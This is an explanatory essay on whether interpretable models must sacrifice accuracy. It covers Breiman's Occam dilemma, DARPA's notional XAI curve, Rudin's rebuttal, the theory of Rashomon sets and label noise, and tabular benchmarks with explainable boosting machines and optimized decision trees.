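# Accuracy and interpretability: the evidence from noisy tabular data and from vision

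## The claimed trade-off and the terms needed to test it

A predictive model is a rule that uses recorded facts about a new case to make a prediction, such as whether a borrower will default, whether a patient will live, or what a photograph shows. A computer fits the rule to past cases whose outcomes are known. Some models fit on an index card and can be worked through by hand, while others consist of millions of numbers that nobody can follow from input to prediction. Many statisticians and computer scientists have held that there is an accuracy–interpretability trade-off, meaning that opaque models predict better and anyone who wants a model they can understand must accept more errors.

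Four families of model come up often in the dispute. A linear model multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, its usual form for yes-or-no outcomes, turns the sum into a probability. Every extra year of age shifts the score by the same amount, whether the person is 19 or 60. A generalized additive model, or GAM, keeps the addition but replaces each weight with a curve, so the score is f₁(age) + f₂(prior arrests) + …. An analyst can plot each curve and see, for instance, that risk falls through the twenties and then levels off.

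A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a case, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A reader can trace any prediction back through the questions that produced it. A convolutional neural network (CNN), long the standard neural network for images, passes small grids of learned weights, called filters, across a picture. Each later layer applies more filters to the results of the one before, and the final prediction depends on thousands of pixels at once.

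### Breiman's dilemma and DARPA's curve

The best-known statement of the trade-off is in Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman, a statistician who helped invent the CART method for fitting decision trees, called it the "Occam dilemma", after the maxim that simpler is better, and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests, which combine the votes of a hundred or so trees, each grown with some randomness, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

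Breiman supported those grades with measurements. On all ten datasets he tested, the forest made fewer errors than a single CART tree, though the size of the gap varied a great deal. On a diabetes table with eight columns, the tree was wrong on 25.3% of cases and the forest on 24.2%. On handwritten ZIP-code digits, where the inputs are 256 pixels, the tree's error rate was 17.1% and the forest's was 6.2%. The forest also halved the error on a breast-cancer table, from 5.9% to 2.9%, so the large gaps were not only on images. He also compared a forest with logistic regression on 155 hepatitis patients and found error rates of 12.3% and 17.4%, a difference of about eight patients. These comparisons show that forests beat CART trees and one logistic regression, but not whether some other readable model would have done better.

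Breiman's answer to the dilemma was to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model. He argued that the goal of an analysis is accurate information about the world, and that a random forest can provide this too. For example, one can scramble the values of a variable and measure how much the forest's error rises.

Bruce Hoadley, who had built credit-scoring models at Fair, Isaac, drew on that experience to disagree with Breiman in a commentary on his article. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) retells the exchange. Hoadley had found that models with 27 to 36 applicant characteristics performed the same on test data, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that the case was an exception. One company's data could hardly show which of them was right about the usual case.

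In August 2016, fifteen years after Breiman's article, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The invitation, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), says there is an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at one end and decision trees at the other, but gives no measurements for it. The next day the programme's manager, Gunning, showed potential applicants a chart of this claim. The chart, in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), has prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other, with the names of techniques placed between them. Neither axis has units, and the label beside the chart reads "notional".

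DARPA's staff consistently presented the curve as a sketch. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, reprinted it in 2019 as a "notional graph", though with slightly stronger wording: decision trees, "less accurate" in 2016, were now "the least accurate". Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, kept the word "notional" in later slides and dated the techniques "circa 2016". The curve showed what the agency believed and what it wanted to fund, which was new methods that would make models easier to explain while keeping their performance high. Funding such methods would make little sense if the agency had thought the trade-off was unavoidable.

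### Rudin's reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, reproduced the chart to criticize it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019, Rudin (2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She pointed out that the chart was not based on data and that it was unclear which algorithms one would run to produce it. Comparing a tree-fitting method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would prove little about trees.

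She also objected that the chart implies a fixed dataset on which several algorithms compete. In practice, analysts look at a model, notice something odd, repair the data and fit again, which is easier with a model they can read. Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, while reading the models and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models. This is one team's account, and cleaner data might have helped an opaque model as well, but it identifies a benefit that a comparison on a fixed dataset cannot measure.

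Breiman wrote "generally" and Rudin wrote "not necessarily", and both can be right because a trade-off could occur in most problems without being necessary in any. Their substantive disagreement is about how often it occurs and in which problems. Rudin goes further in her 2025 essay than in her earlier paper, holding that Hoadley's experience is the norm for noisy outcomes. She also suggests that Breiman saw a trade-off because he seems to have meant linear models and CART trees by "simple", and left out GAMs and trees that a computer has optimized as a whole.

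### What the two words mean

Accuracy, the easier term to define, is how well a model predicts cases it did not train on. Training cases don't count because a model can do well on them by memorizing them. In their draft *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers of machine learning Grote and Buchholz define accuracy as the average loss on cases outside the training set, where loss measures how far a prediction is from the truth. Researchers use several scores. The simplest is the share of cases the model gets right. Another common score, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

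Interpretability has no agreed definition, and Rudin thinks there cannot be a single one for all fields. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes several meanings. In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person can simulate it by working through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. In a looser sense, it is interpretable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A GAM with forty curves is hard to simulate but easy to read curve by curve. Lipton also includes properties of the training procedure, such as whether it provably settles on one solution, but these rarely matter in the dispute over accuracy. Finally, some people call a model interpretable when they receive a post hoc explanation, which is produced after training and may be a sentence of text, a set of similar past cases or a map of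 the image regions that influenced the answer.

Two of Lipton's warnings apply to the trade-off. First, a model's family does not guarantee that it is interpretable, since a linear model with thousands of variables or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Second, a model has readable parts only if each input means something on its own. Even then, the meaning of a part can change with the other inputs. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

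A test of the trade-off should not count post hoc explanation as interpretability. Such explanation leaves the model unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy, and counting it would eliminate the trade-off by definition. Rudin also observes that an explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere would simply replace it, so any real explanation must be wrong somewhere; one that agrees with the model on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%. The claim worth testing therefore concerns interpretable models in the narrower sense, those whose own form lets a person follow how they reach a prediction. Rudin defines their opposite, a black box, as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Only the complicated kind matters for the trade-off, since keeping a model secret does not make it more accurate.

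### What would make a trade-off real

Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a genuine trade-off. It must be impossible to satisfy both aims together, and the choice between them must be hard, in that each option is better than the other in some respect. For example, a government that runs a randomized trial of a new policy gets reliable estimates but leaves half the participants with what looks like the worse deal. If another study design gave equally good estimates without the unfairness, there would be no trade-off.

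The claim about models can fail in two ways. A readable model may match the best opaque one, so that both aims are met, or one aim may clearly outweigh the other. Grote and Buchholz give AlphaFold, the neural network that predicts protein structures, as an example of the second case, because accurate hypotheses for laboratories to check currently matter more than insight into how proteins fold. They assume for the sake of argument that the trade-off exists, but they know of no proof. They contrast it with a conflict between two statistical definitions of fairness, which an impossibility theorem does prove. One obstacle to a proof of the trade-off is that a theorem needs fixed terms, and "interpretable" is vague or at least depends on context.

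If interpretable models are a subset of all models, the best interpretable model can at most match the best model overall. The important question is how large the gap is. On real data the gap can even reverse, because a flexible model fitted to a limited sample may learn chance patterns in the sample and then predict worse than a rigid one.

Disputes about the trade-off also tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether an accurate, readable model exists for the problem, whether anyone can find it, and whether people can do anything useful with it.

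Breiman's B for trees shows how existence and discovery get confused. CART builds a tree by choosing one question at a time, with rules of thumb for where to split and what to prune, and never searches for the best tree overall. A mediocre CART tree is thus weak evidence that no good tree exists. Newer methods attack the whole problem at once. They look for the model that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

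where the size might be the number of leaves in a tree. With λ at 0.01, an extra leaf must remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. Problems of this type are computationally hard in the worst case, and Rudin concedes that readable models can demand a good deal of computing time and expert labour, which many organizations do not have. For such an organization the trade-off is real in practice even where a good readable model exists. As for usefulness, Grote and Buchholz describe the results of experiments with users as brittle.

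### The error floor

How much accuracy is lost by using a simple model depends partly on how accurate any model could be with the same inputs. If the recorded facts about a group of borrowers are identical and 70% of them default, no model can tell which ones will. The most accurate prediction is that everyone will default, which is right 70% of the time. Predicting default for only some of them, chosen at random, would be less accurate. The remaining 30% is the error floor, the lowest error any model can reach from the given inputs (statisticians call it the Bayes error).

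A crude rule can reach this ceiling as easily as a refined one, because it only has to put the group on the right side of 50%. If the group's true risk is 70%, an estimate of 55% gives as many correct predictions as an estimate of 70%. Scores that grade the probability itself would penalize the 55% estimate.

Now suppose the inputs almost determine the outcome, as when 99% of the pictures with a given appearance show a chair. The best possible accuracy is then 99%, and mistakes reduce accuracy far more. In general, if a share p of a group is positive, a model that predicts the less common outcome for that group loses |2p − 1| in accuracy on it, which is 40 percentage points when p is 70% and 98 when p is 99%. Suppose a simple model misses some structure and so predicts the less likely outcome for a tenth of all cases. Its accuracy falls from 70% to 66% if the likelier outcome has a 70% chance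 in each case, and from 99% to about 89% if that chance is 99%.

Noise can reduce the accuracy lost by choosing a simple model, but it does not always eliminate the loss. Suppose the risk is 70% for young men and old women and 30% for young women and old men, with all four groups the same size. The outcome is as noisy as before. A model that adds one effect for age and one for sex cannot detect the pattern, because young and old people have the same average risk, as do men and women. Its accuracy is 50%, when 70% is possible. A tree with two levels of questions reaches 70%, although a method that picks one question at a time may not find that tree, since neither question helps alone. The claim that simple models usually suffice on noisy data therefore needs a further argument, and Rudin's relies on the large number of almost equally accurate models that noise tends to allow.

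### Two differences between tables and images

The common distinction between stochastic domains, such as lending or criminal justice, and perceptual ones, such as vision, combines two separate differences.

One necessary distinction is between noisy and near-certain outcomes. Two defendants with the same age and record may later behave differently, whereas in Rudin's example, a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. Noise depends on the data recorded as well as on the world. Breiman described it as the effect of unmeasured variables, so adding a column to a dataset can lower the minimum achievable error, and blurring a photograph can raise it.

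The other difference is that a tabular input, such as age or number of late payments, means something by itself, while the brightness of one pixel does not. Moving a chair slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels without changing what the picture shows.

Rudin has relied on each of these in turn. In her 2019 paper, she based her case on structured data with "naturally meaningful features", where she found little difference between complex and simple classifiers after preprocessing. She acknowledged that deep learning had greatly improved computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she thought some forms of it could be built in without loss of accuracy. In the 2025 essay, she emphasizes noise instead, arguing that neural networks dominate vision and language because the labels there are nearly certain, and that they have made little difference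 on noisy problems because they are unable to.

The two accounts agree on loan tables, which combine noisy outcomes with meaningful columns, and on photographs of chairs, which combine near-certain labels with raw pixels. They differ on mixed cases, such as predicting from a chest X-ray whether a patient will be alive in five years, where the inputs are raw and the outcome is uncertain. Human effort can also turn raw inputs into meaningful ones. In the 1970s Breiman had to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, long strings of numbers that record the weights of molecular fragments. He researched the marks that chlorine leaves, turned them into 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and used a decision tree to select among them. The tree was right on 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

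Noise affects how much accuracy a simple formula loses, while the meaning of the inputs affects whether anyone can understand the formula. A linear model of the 256 pixels in a ZIP-code digit is about as simple as an image model can be, but a person would learn almost nothing from the weight on pixel 140.

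## Theory: why noisy outcomes leave room for simple models

Breiman's 2001 article also contains an idea that Rudin later used to argue against his Occam dilemma. Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same dataset about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film, which presents one murder from four points of view. He took it as a warning that a good fit does not show a model to be true. Rudin infers from the same effect that when many models fit a dataset well, some of them are probably simple. She and her colleagues have tried to prove versions of this and to explain why noisy outcomes should produce so many good models.

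### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

The formal treatment begins with a fixed class of models F, for example all decision trees of a certain depth. Write L̂(f) for the share of training cases that model f gets wrong, and let f̂ be the model in F with the lowest L̂. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, define the Rashomon set as every model in the class that comes within a margin θ of the best one:

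{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

If the best tree is wrong on 23% of the training cases and θ is 0.03, the set consists of all trees in F that are wrong on at most 26%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr also define a true Rashomon set, which uses a margin γ and L(f), the error that f would have on the whole population. A large true set can guarantee that a simpler model exists, but they work mostly with the training version because nobody can observe the whole population.

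The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that lies in the Rashomon set. For a finite class, it is the number of good models divided by the number of all models. For a continuous class, such as linear models with real-valued weights, volumes replace counts. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are about 194 billion decision trees with three splits on every path, counting every choice of splits and every way to label the eight leaves. If a million of these trees lie within the margin, the ratio is about five in a million, so a class can contain many good models and still have a tiny ratio.

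Algorithms that list a whole Rashomon set are recent. One of them, TreeFARMS, finds every decision tree whose error plus a penalty for size is close to the minimum. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows a set of 1,365 small trees that TreeFARMS found for COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants. The paper also illustrates a way to detect a large Rashomon set with less computation. The researchers fitted seven kinds of model, from logistic regression to an eight-layer neural network, to a table of loan applicants from the credit-scoring company FICO. Test accuracy ranged only from 69.7% to 73.8%, but the models relied on the variables to different degrees. Scrambling an external risk rating raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% and that of a two-layer additive model by only 1%.

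The 2022 paper recommends making this comparison before looking for a simple model, because the search can be slow and the comparison helps show whether it is likely to succeed. When several unrelated methods score about the same without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search is probably worth the time. The test is not conclusive, since all the methods might miss the same pattern.

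### From many good models to a simple one

Showing that some of the many good models are simple requires a way to measure the distance between models. One convenient measure for two classifiers is the share of cases on which their predictions differ. The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the simpler class lies inside the larger class F. Second, the Rashomon set contains a ball, meaning a good model and every member of F within distance δ of it. Third, the simpler class covers F, meaning that every member of F has a simple model within δ.

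By the covering assumption, there is a simple model within δ of the model at the centre of the ball. Every model in F that close to the centre is good by the ball assumption, so the simple model is good. If the Rashomon set has room for several such balls with centres at least 2δ apart, each contains its own simple model. Rudin and colleagues conclude that the set holds at least as many simple models as the largest number of such balls, called its packing number. Rudin illustrates this with polynomials. A ball around a wiggly polynomial of high degree includes some smoother functions, and if the ball is large enough, the simplest of them may be polynomials of lower degree.

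If the distance between two classifiers is the share of cases on which they disagree, the ball assumption always holds. Two classifiers that disagree on 3% of cases can differ in error by at most 3 percentage points, so with a margin of 3 points, the Rashomon set contains the ball of radius 3% around the best model. The argument then depends on the covering assumption, which is that some simple model gives the same answer as the best complex one on at least 97% of cases.

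Rudin and colleagues consider the covering assumption reasonable for trees. They cite a theorem that any boosted ensemble, a model that adds up many small trees, is equivalent to a single deeper tree. That tree may be far too large to read, but they add that shallow trees stay close to deep ones as long as the deep ones have not overfitted. In their experience, a single tree of about depth five often performs about as well as a boosted ensemble on tabular data, though this may not hold for datasets they have not seen.

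It fails for some classes of functions. Twenty yes-or-no variables can take about a million combinations, and a rule may assign either label to each, so there are 2 to the power of about a million possible rules. The 194 billion trees of depth three can be close to only a tiny fraction of them. For example, suppose the label is "yes" exactly when an odd number of ten switches are on, and all settings are equally common. A tree that checks all ten switches is always right, but a tree that checks nine or fewer on every path is right half the time, the same as guessing. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a good shallow tree in this case.

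### How noise moves models closer together

None of this has involved noise yet. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, introduce it by flipping each label with some probability r below one half. A model that was wrong on a share L of cases is now wrong in two situations. Either it was wrong before and the label stayed the same, which accounts for (1 − r)L of all cases, or it was right before and the label flipped, which accounts for r(1 − L). The new error is the sum,

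(1 − 2r)L + r.

For example, two models might have errors of 5% and 10%. If each label is flipped with probability r = 0.2, the first model's error rises to 0.6 × 5% + 20% = 23% and the second's to 26%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3. A Rashomon set with a margin of 3 points would exclude the second model before the flips but include it afterwards.

The same factor lets a model differ more from the best one and still be good enough. A model that disagrees with the best one on a share d of cases now has an error rate at most (1 − 2r)d higher. With a margin of 3 points and r = 0.2, it can disagree on 3%/0.6 = 5% of cases, up from 3% without noise. If r is 0.4, it can disagree on 15%, so a simple model is good enough if it matches the complex one on 85% of cases. This is the most direct way noise leaves room for simple models, and it holds however many cases the analyst has.

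Flipping labels with the same probability everywhere never changes which of two models is better, and it does not create accurate simple models where there were none. In the example with ten switches, the correct rule has an error of 20% after the flips, while the shallow trees still have an error of 50%. Noise has reduced the gap from 50 points to 30, which is still far larger than any reasonable margin.

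Noise shrinks the gap between the two models above only when it also affects the outcomes that the model will face in use. Predictions about reoffending are like this, because no more accurate record exists of what a defendant was "really" going to do. Mislabelled photographs can make training harder without making the correct answer uncertain. If a fifth of the photographs in a training set have the wrong label and the test set is correct, the two models still have test errors of 5% and 10%, so the gap is still 5 points. Semenova and colleagues report that real datasets have between 8% and 38.5% label noise, but three of the five works they cite for that range are about collections of images, where the noise consists of wrong labels.

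### The four steps from noise to a larger ratio

In their 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues describe how noise can lead indirectly to simpler models, through the analyst's choices. Noise increases the variance of the loss, which worsens generalization from training cases to new ones. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class of models. This class has a larger share of good models than the original one, and the analyst may then find a still simpler model among them.

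The first step has been proved for several kinds of noise. A classifier's loss on one case is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so a model with error L has a loss variance of L(1 − L). This variance rises as L approaches one half. Flipping labels moves every error below one half closer to one half, which raises the variance. For the model with 5% error, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 before the flips and 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.177 after them. Semenova and colleagues prove similar results for flips that are more likely for some groups than others, and for noise that arises when two bell-shaped clouds of data move closer together.

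For the second step, they derive an upper bound on how far a model's true error can exceed its training error. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ now stands for a small chance of failure, every model in the true Rashomon set satisfies

L(f) − L̂(f) ≤ (2/3n) log(R/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(R/δ)).

Here n is the number of training cases, R is the number of models in the true Rashomon set, and σ² is the largest loss variance of any model in that set. More noise raises σ², which raises the bound. The formula covers only models in the true set. If training selects a model outside it, the model's true error will almost certainly exceed its training error by about γ or more, a gap the analyst should notice when testing on held-out data.

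This step is weaker than the first, because a higher upper bound allows a larger gap between training and true error without guaranteeing one. An analyst also can't calculate the bound, since R and σ² depend on the whole population. Semenova and colleagues treat it as a guide to which quantities matter. They also supported it with an experiment on four real datasets, in which the gap between training and held-out error for CART trees of fixed depth grew as they flipped more labels.

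The third step describes what a sensible analyst does, so they support it with simulations instead of a theorem. In place of the analyst they used cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data, fits a model to the rest and scores it on the part set aside. When they used this procedure to set the depth of a CART tree, it selected shallower trees as the share of flipped labels increased. In a similar experiment with boosted trees, the best number of trees in the ensemble fell. Noise therefore led a standard procedure to select smaller models even without the final step.

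The fourth step has been proved for decision trees under certain conditions. The variables must all be yes-or-no, and the trees must be full, with every path the same length. Each leaf of a good tree must get enough more cases right than wrong that reversing its label would push the tree out of the Rashomon set. Some variables must be too weak to produce a good tree by themselves, and there must not be too many variables for the depth. Under these conditions, each choice of questions allows at most one good way to label the leaves. A tree of depth two has four leaves and 16 possible labellings, so at least 15 out of every 16 such trees are bad. There are 256 labellings at depth three and 65,536 at depth four, where at least 65,535 out of every 65,536 trees are bad. Good trees become rarer as the class grows because there are many more ways to label the leaves wrongly.

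In their proof, Semenova and colleagues count as good every correctly labelled tree that uses at least one variable from outside the weak group. Their assumptions imply that a good tree must use such a variable, but not that every tree that uses one is good, so the theorem needs a stronger assumption than the ones they state. Their measurements do not depend on the theorem. They computed ratios on 19 datasets, using trees of depth one to seven on 14 of them and linear models with one to four variables on six, with one dataset apparently in both groups. For the linear models, they counted distinct patterns of predictions instead of models. The ratio fell as the class became more complex for both trees and linear models.

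In this last step, the ratio is larger in the simpler class whether or not the labels are noisy. A large ratio does not show that a class is accurate, because it compares each model only with the best in its own class. Even a class whose only model is terrible has a Rashomon ratio of 1. The evidence that the simpler class is accurate has to come from the third step, in which the analyst saw it do at least as well on held-out data. In their slides for the paper, Semenova and colleagues are careful to say that noise "leads to" larger ratios, but that larger ratios "correlate with" the existence of simpler models.

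### More direct evidence that noise multiplies good models

Another experiment in the 2023 paper changes only the noise and keeps the model class fixed, which avoids the problem of comparing different classes. Semenova and colleagues used TreeFARMS to list the good sparse trees of depth four for 12 datasets. They then flipped up to 25% of the labels, with 25 random draws at each noise level, and listed the good trees again each time. On average, the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose with the noise. Datasets that were hard to predict from the start, such as COMPAS and the FICO loans, also had more good trees than cleaner datasets did.

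The good models also became more varied. Semenova and colleagues measure this with pattern diversity, the average share of cases on which two distinct sets of predictions from the Rashomon set disagree. If the best model has training error L̂ and the margin is θ, diversity can be at most 2(L̂ + θ)(1 − L̂ − θ) + 2θ. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the limit is about 13% when the best model's error is 5%, and about 38% when it is 23%. When the best model is almost perfect, other models can't differ from it much and still be nearly as accurate. In the experiment, diversity rose with noise on most of the datasets and stayed about level on two, including the FICO data, which were already noisy.

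Like the generalization bound, this limit is an upper bound, and the paper gives no matching lower bound. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is "mostly supported by experiments". Their analysis also mostly scores models by counting right and wrong answers. Under some other losses, such as the exponential loss, one badly misclassified outlier can determine which models count as good, and the Rashomon set may then be small no matter how noisy the data are.

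None of these results specifies how simple a good model can be. In *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, Boner, Chen and colleagues study how much simpler a model can become at a given level of noise without losing performance. They list eight tabular datasets on reoffending and credit on which decision trees with four to ten leaves match the accuracy of black boxes.

### Why sample size matters

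The bound from the second step increases with the variance and decreases with the number of cases. The table below gives its value for a Rashomon set of a million models with δ = 0.05. These values are based on the simplifying assumptions that the model with 5% error has the largest loss variance in the set and that the set stays the same size after the flips.

| Labels flipped | Loss variance | Permitted gap, 1,000 cases | Permitted gap, 1 million cases |
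|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0475 | 0.051 | 0.0013 |
| 20% | 0.177 | 0.088 | 0.0025 |

With 1,000 cases, the permitted gap between true and training error rises from about 5 points to about 9. Both are larger than the 3 points that separate the two models after the flips, so the analyst can't conclude from the bound that the model with the lower training error is better. With a million cases and the same noise, the permitted gap is a quarter of a point, so the analyst can trust a 3-point difference and has no statistical reason to choose a simpler, less accurate model.

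For 1,000 cases and a million models, a standard bound that ignores the variance permits a gap of about 9 points, whether or not the labels are noisy. The guarantee for clean labels is much better than this, but with noisy labels the rise from 5 to 9 removes almost all of that advantage.

Comparing two models requires fewer cases than these bounds, which have to hold for a million models at once. Suppose an analyst tests just the two models on the same new cases, and they disagree on 10% of them. The analyst needs about 160 test cases with clean labels, or about 440 after the flips, for the expected difference in error to be twice its standard error. Noise makes the better model harder to identify, but a test set about three times as large is enough to compensate.

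*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) takes a more general approach, treating interpretability as a constraint on learning without defining it. Someone decides which models count as interpretable, and the learning procedure must choose among those. In standard learning theory, such a constraint has two effects. If the best interpretable model is worse than the best model overall, more data cannot close that gap. The smaller class of models also gives some protection against fitting chance patterns, but this matters less as the sample grows.

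A hypothetical example shows how the balance can change with sample size. Suppose the best model overall has a true error of 23% and the best interpretable model has 26%. With 1,000 cases, searching the large class might produce a model whose error is 6 points above that of the best model in the class, while searching the interpretable class produces one only 2 points above its best. The errors are then 29% and 28%, so restricting the search to interpretable models improves accuracy. With a million cases, these excesses might fall to 0.2 and 0.1 points, giving errors of 23.2% and 26.1%, so the restriction increases error by almost 3 points. If the interpretable class contains one of the best models overall, the restriction does not reduce accuracy at any sample size. A large Rashomon set is supposed to make this likely.

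Noise therefore favours simple models most when data are scarce. The argument is strong for the many medical and criminal-justice tables that have thousands of rows. It is much weaker for language modelling, where the next word is uncertain but the training text is enormous. Rudin's claim that neural networks cannot help on noisy problems goes further than these theorems, which allow a complex model to be more accurate if there is enough data to train it and the simple models miss part of the pattern.

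### Reading too much into the size of a Rashomon set

The Rashomon ratio depends partly on how the analyst describes the models. In a class where each model predicts the same probability p for everyone, the good models might be those with p between 0.6 and 0.8. If the class is spread evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1, the ratio is 20%. The analyst could instead describe each model by its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and spread the class evenly from −5 to 5. This class covers almost the same models, but the good ones now make up only about 10% of it. The formal definition allows for this by including a prior, which gives each model a weight, and it takes the weights as equal unless the analyst specifies otherwise. But when the models vary continuously, which weights count as equal depends on how the models are described.

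A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more good models, either. Semenova and colleagues prove that adding random noise to the input variables raises the ratio for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. The noise acts like a stronger penalty, which shrinks both the Rashomon set and the whole model class, but shrinks the class faster. In an example with one variable and suitably chosen numbers, doubling the penalty makes the set 5% smaller but raises the ratio by a third. For finding a simple model in the set, its contents matter more than this ratio.

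Small Rashomon sets are also easy to construct. Rudin and colleagues describe doing so by generating labels without noise from a complicated function, as in the example of the ten switches. They point out that anyone who explains a black box by fitting a simpler model to its predictions is in the same situation. The black box always gives the same answer for the same input, so its predictions contain no noise. An analyst who fits a small tree to those predictions should therefore expect to lose fidelity, even when a small tree fitted directly to the noisy outcomes would predict them as well as the black box does.

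Large Rashomon sets can also occur without noise. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which the correct label is rarely in doubt. Almost any learning method does well on it, which they attribute to the large distance between the classes. So the absence of noise in vision does not by itself show that simple models must fail there.

The MNIST example also shows that a simple model may not be readable. In the theory, a model is simpler if it comes from a smaller class, such as polynomials of lower degree or trees with fewer levels. A linear model of digit pixels is simple in this sense, but a person learns almost nothing from its weights. The packing argument can prove that a Rashomon set contains a model from the simple class. Whether a person can read that model depends on what the inputs mean, which the theory does not account for.

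Work on larger vision networks shows the same difficulty. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) studied systems for tasks that included medical images of eyes and skin. According to Rudin and colleagues, D'Amour's team found that the random seed alone, an arbitrary number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training cases, could dramatically change how the final model behaved. Semenova and colleagues (2022) connect this finding with large Rashomon sets. But having many good models helps only if some of them belong to a readable class. Networks that differ only in their seeds have the same architecture and the same millions of weights, so a person who cannot follow one of them cannot follow the others.

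The argument for simple models has less support for photographs of chairs than for loan tables, for two reasons. The labels are nearly certain, so errors are not compressed, and a simple model has to agree with the best network almost everywhere to be as accurate. Also, no familiar readable class, such as small trees or additive curves over pixels, is known to approximate the accurate networks closely. The theorems give conditions under which a good simple model exists, but when those conditions fail, such a model may or may not exist. A readable class built on recognizable parts of objects, for example, rather than raw pixels, could still approximate the accurate networks closely enough.

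## Benchmarks on tabular data

Benchmarks help show how often interpretable models match opaque ones on real tabular data. Researchers run many methods on many datasets under the same rules and compare the scores on held-out cases.

The computer scientist Robert Holte made an early comparison of this kind in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993), where he tested rules that use a single variable. On most of his datasets, the best such rule was as accurate as the rules that most learning programs produced. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand argued more broadly that simple methods usually achieve most of the available accuracy, and that the small advantage of elaborate ones may vanish in use. The population may change, some recorded labels may be wrong, or the score that researchers optimized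 may differ from what users need.

Both interpretable and opaque models have improved since then. The interpretable ones now include GAMs fitted by boosting and decision trees optimized as a whole, while the opaque ones include large boosted ensembles and neural networks pretrained on synthetic tables.

### Fitting the strongest readable models

The readable model that does best in recent benchmarks is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It is a GAM with a few two-variable terms added:

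score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one variable, and each fⱼₖ is a surface for a pair of variables. If the outcome is a number, such as a price, the score is the prediction. If the outcome is yes or no, the score is the log-odds, which a fixed formula turns into a probability.

Boosting builds the curves out of many small corrections. The software sorts each variable's values into bins and starts with every curve flat. It then calculates the errors in the current predictions, fits a very small tree to them using only the first variable, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that variable's curve. Suppose the first variable is the age of a house, and houses in one age band sell for $10,000 more than the model currently predicts. With a fraction of 0.01, the curve rises by $100 over that band. The software recalculates the errors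 before moving to the next variable, and cycles through all the variables in this way, often for thousands of rounds.

Because each of these trees uses only one variable, all the trees for house age add up to a single curve that an analyst can plot. In an ordinary boosted ensemble, each tree may use several variables, so the trees do not add up to a separate curve for each variable. The small steps and the fixed rotation also prevent a pattern shared by several variables from being attributed entirely to the first one fitted. If income and rent carry much the same information, both curves will reflect it. This makes the fit more stable, but a reader who looks only at the income curve may underestimate how much income matters.

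The software adds pair terms after it has fitted the one-variable curves. A table with 30 variables has 435 pairs, and a model with 435 surfaces would be slow to fit and tedious to read. In 2013 Lou, Caruana and colleagues introduced a quick test for choosing among the pairs. The software freezes the one-variable curves, cuts both variables in each pair once, and measures how much of the remaining error the resulting four cells would remove. It keeps only the highest-scoring pairs and uses boosting to fit a surface for each. This lets an EBM represent the earlier example in which risk depended on age and sex together. It still cannot represent the example with ten switches, because no pair of switches carries any information about the answer.

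Programs that optimize a whole decision tree, instead of choosing one question at a time as CART does, cannot check billions of trees individually, so they use bounds to rule out most of them without examining each one. Suppose the program minimizes a score equal to the error rate plus 0.01 for each leaf, and the best tree so far has four leaves and an error of 23%, for a score of 0.27. A tree with 27 leaves scores at least 0.27 even if it makes no mistakes, so the program can ignore all trees with 27 or more leaves.

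Noise can tighten the bound, because any tree must misclassify some cases when identical inputs have different labels. If these unavoidable errors make up at least 15% of the training cases, no tree with 12 or more leaves can beat 0.27, and the program can ignore those trees too.

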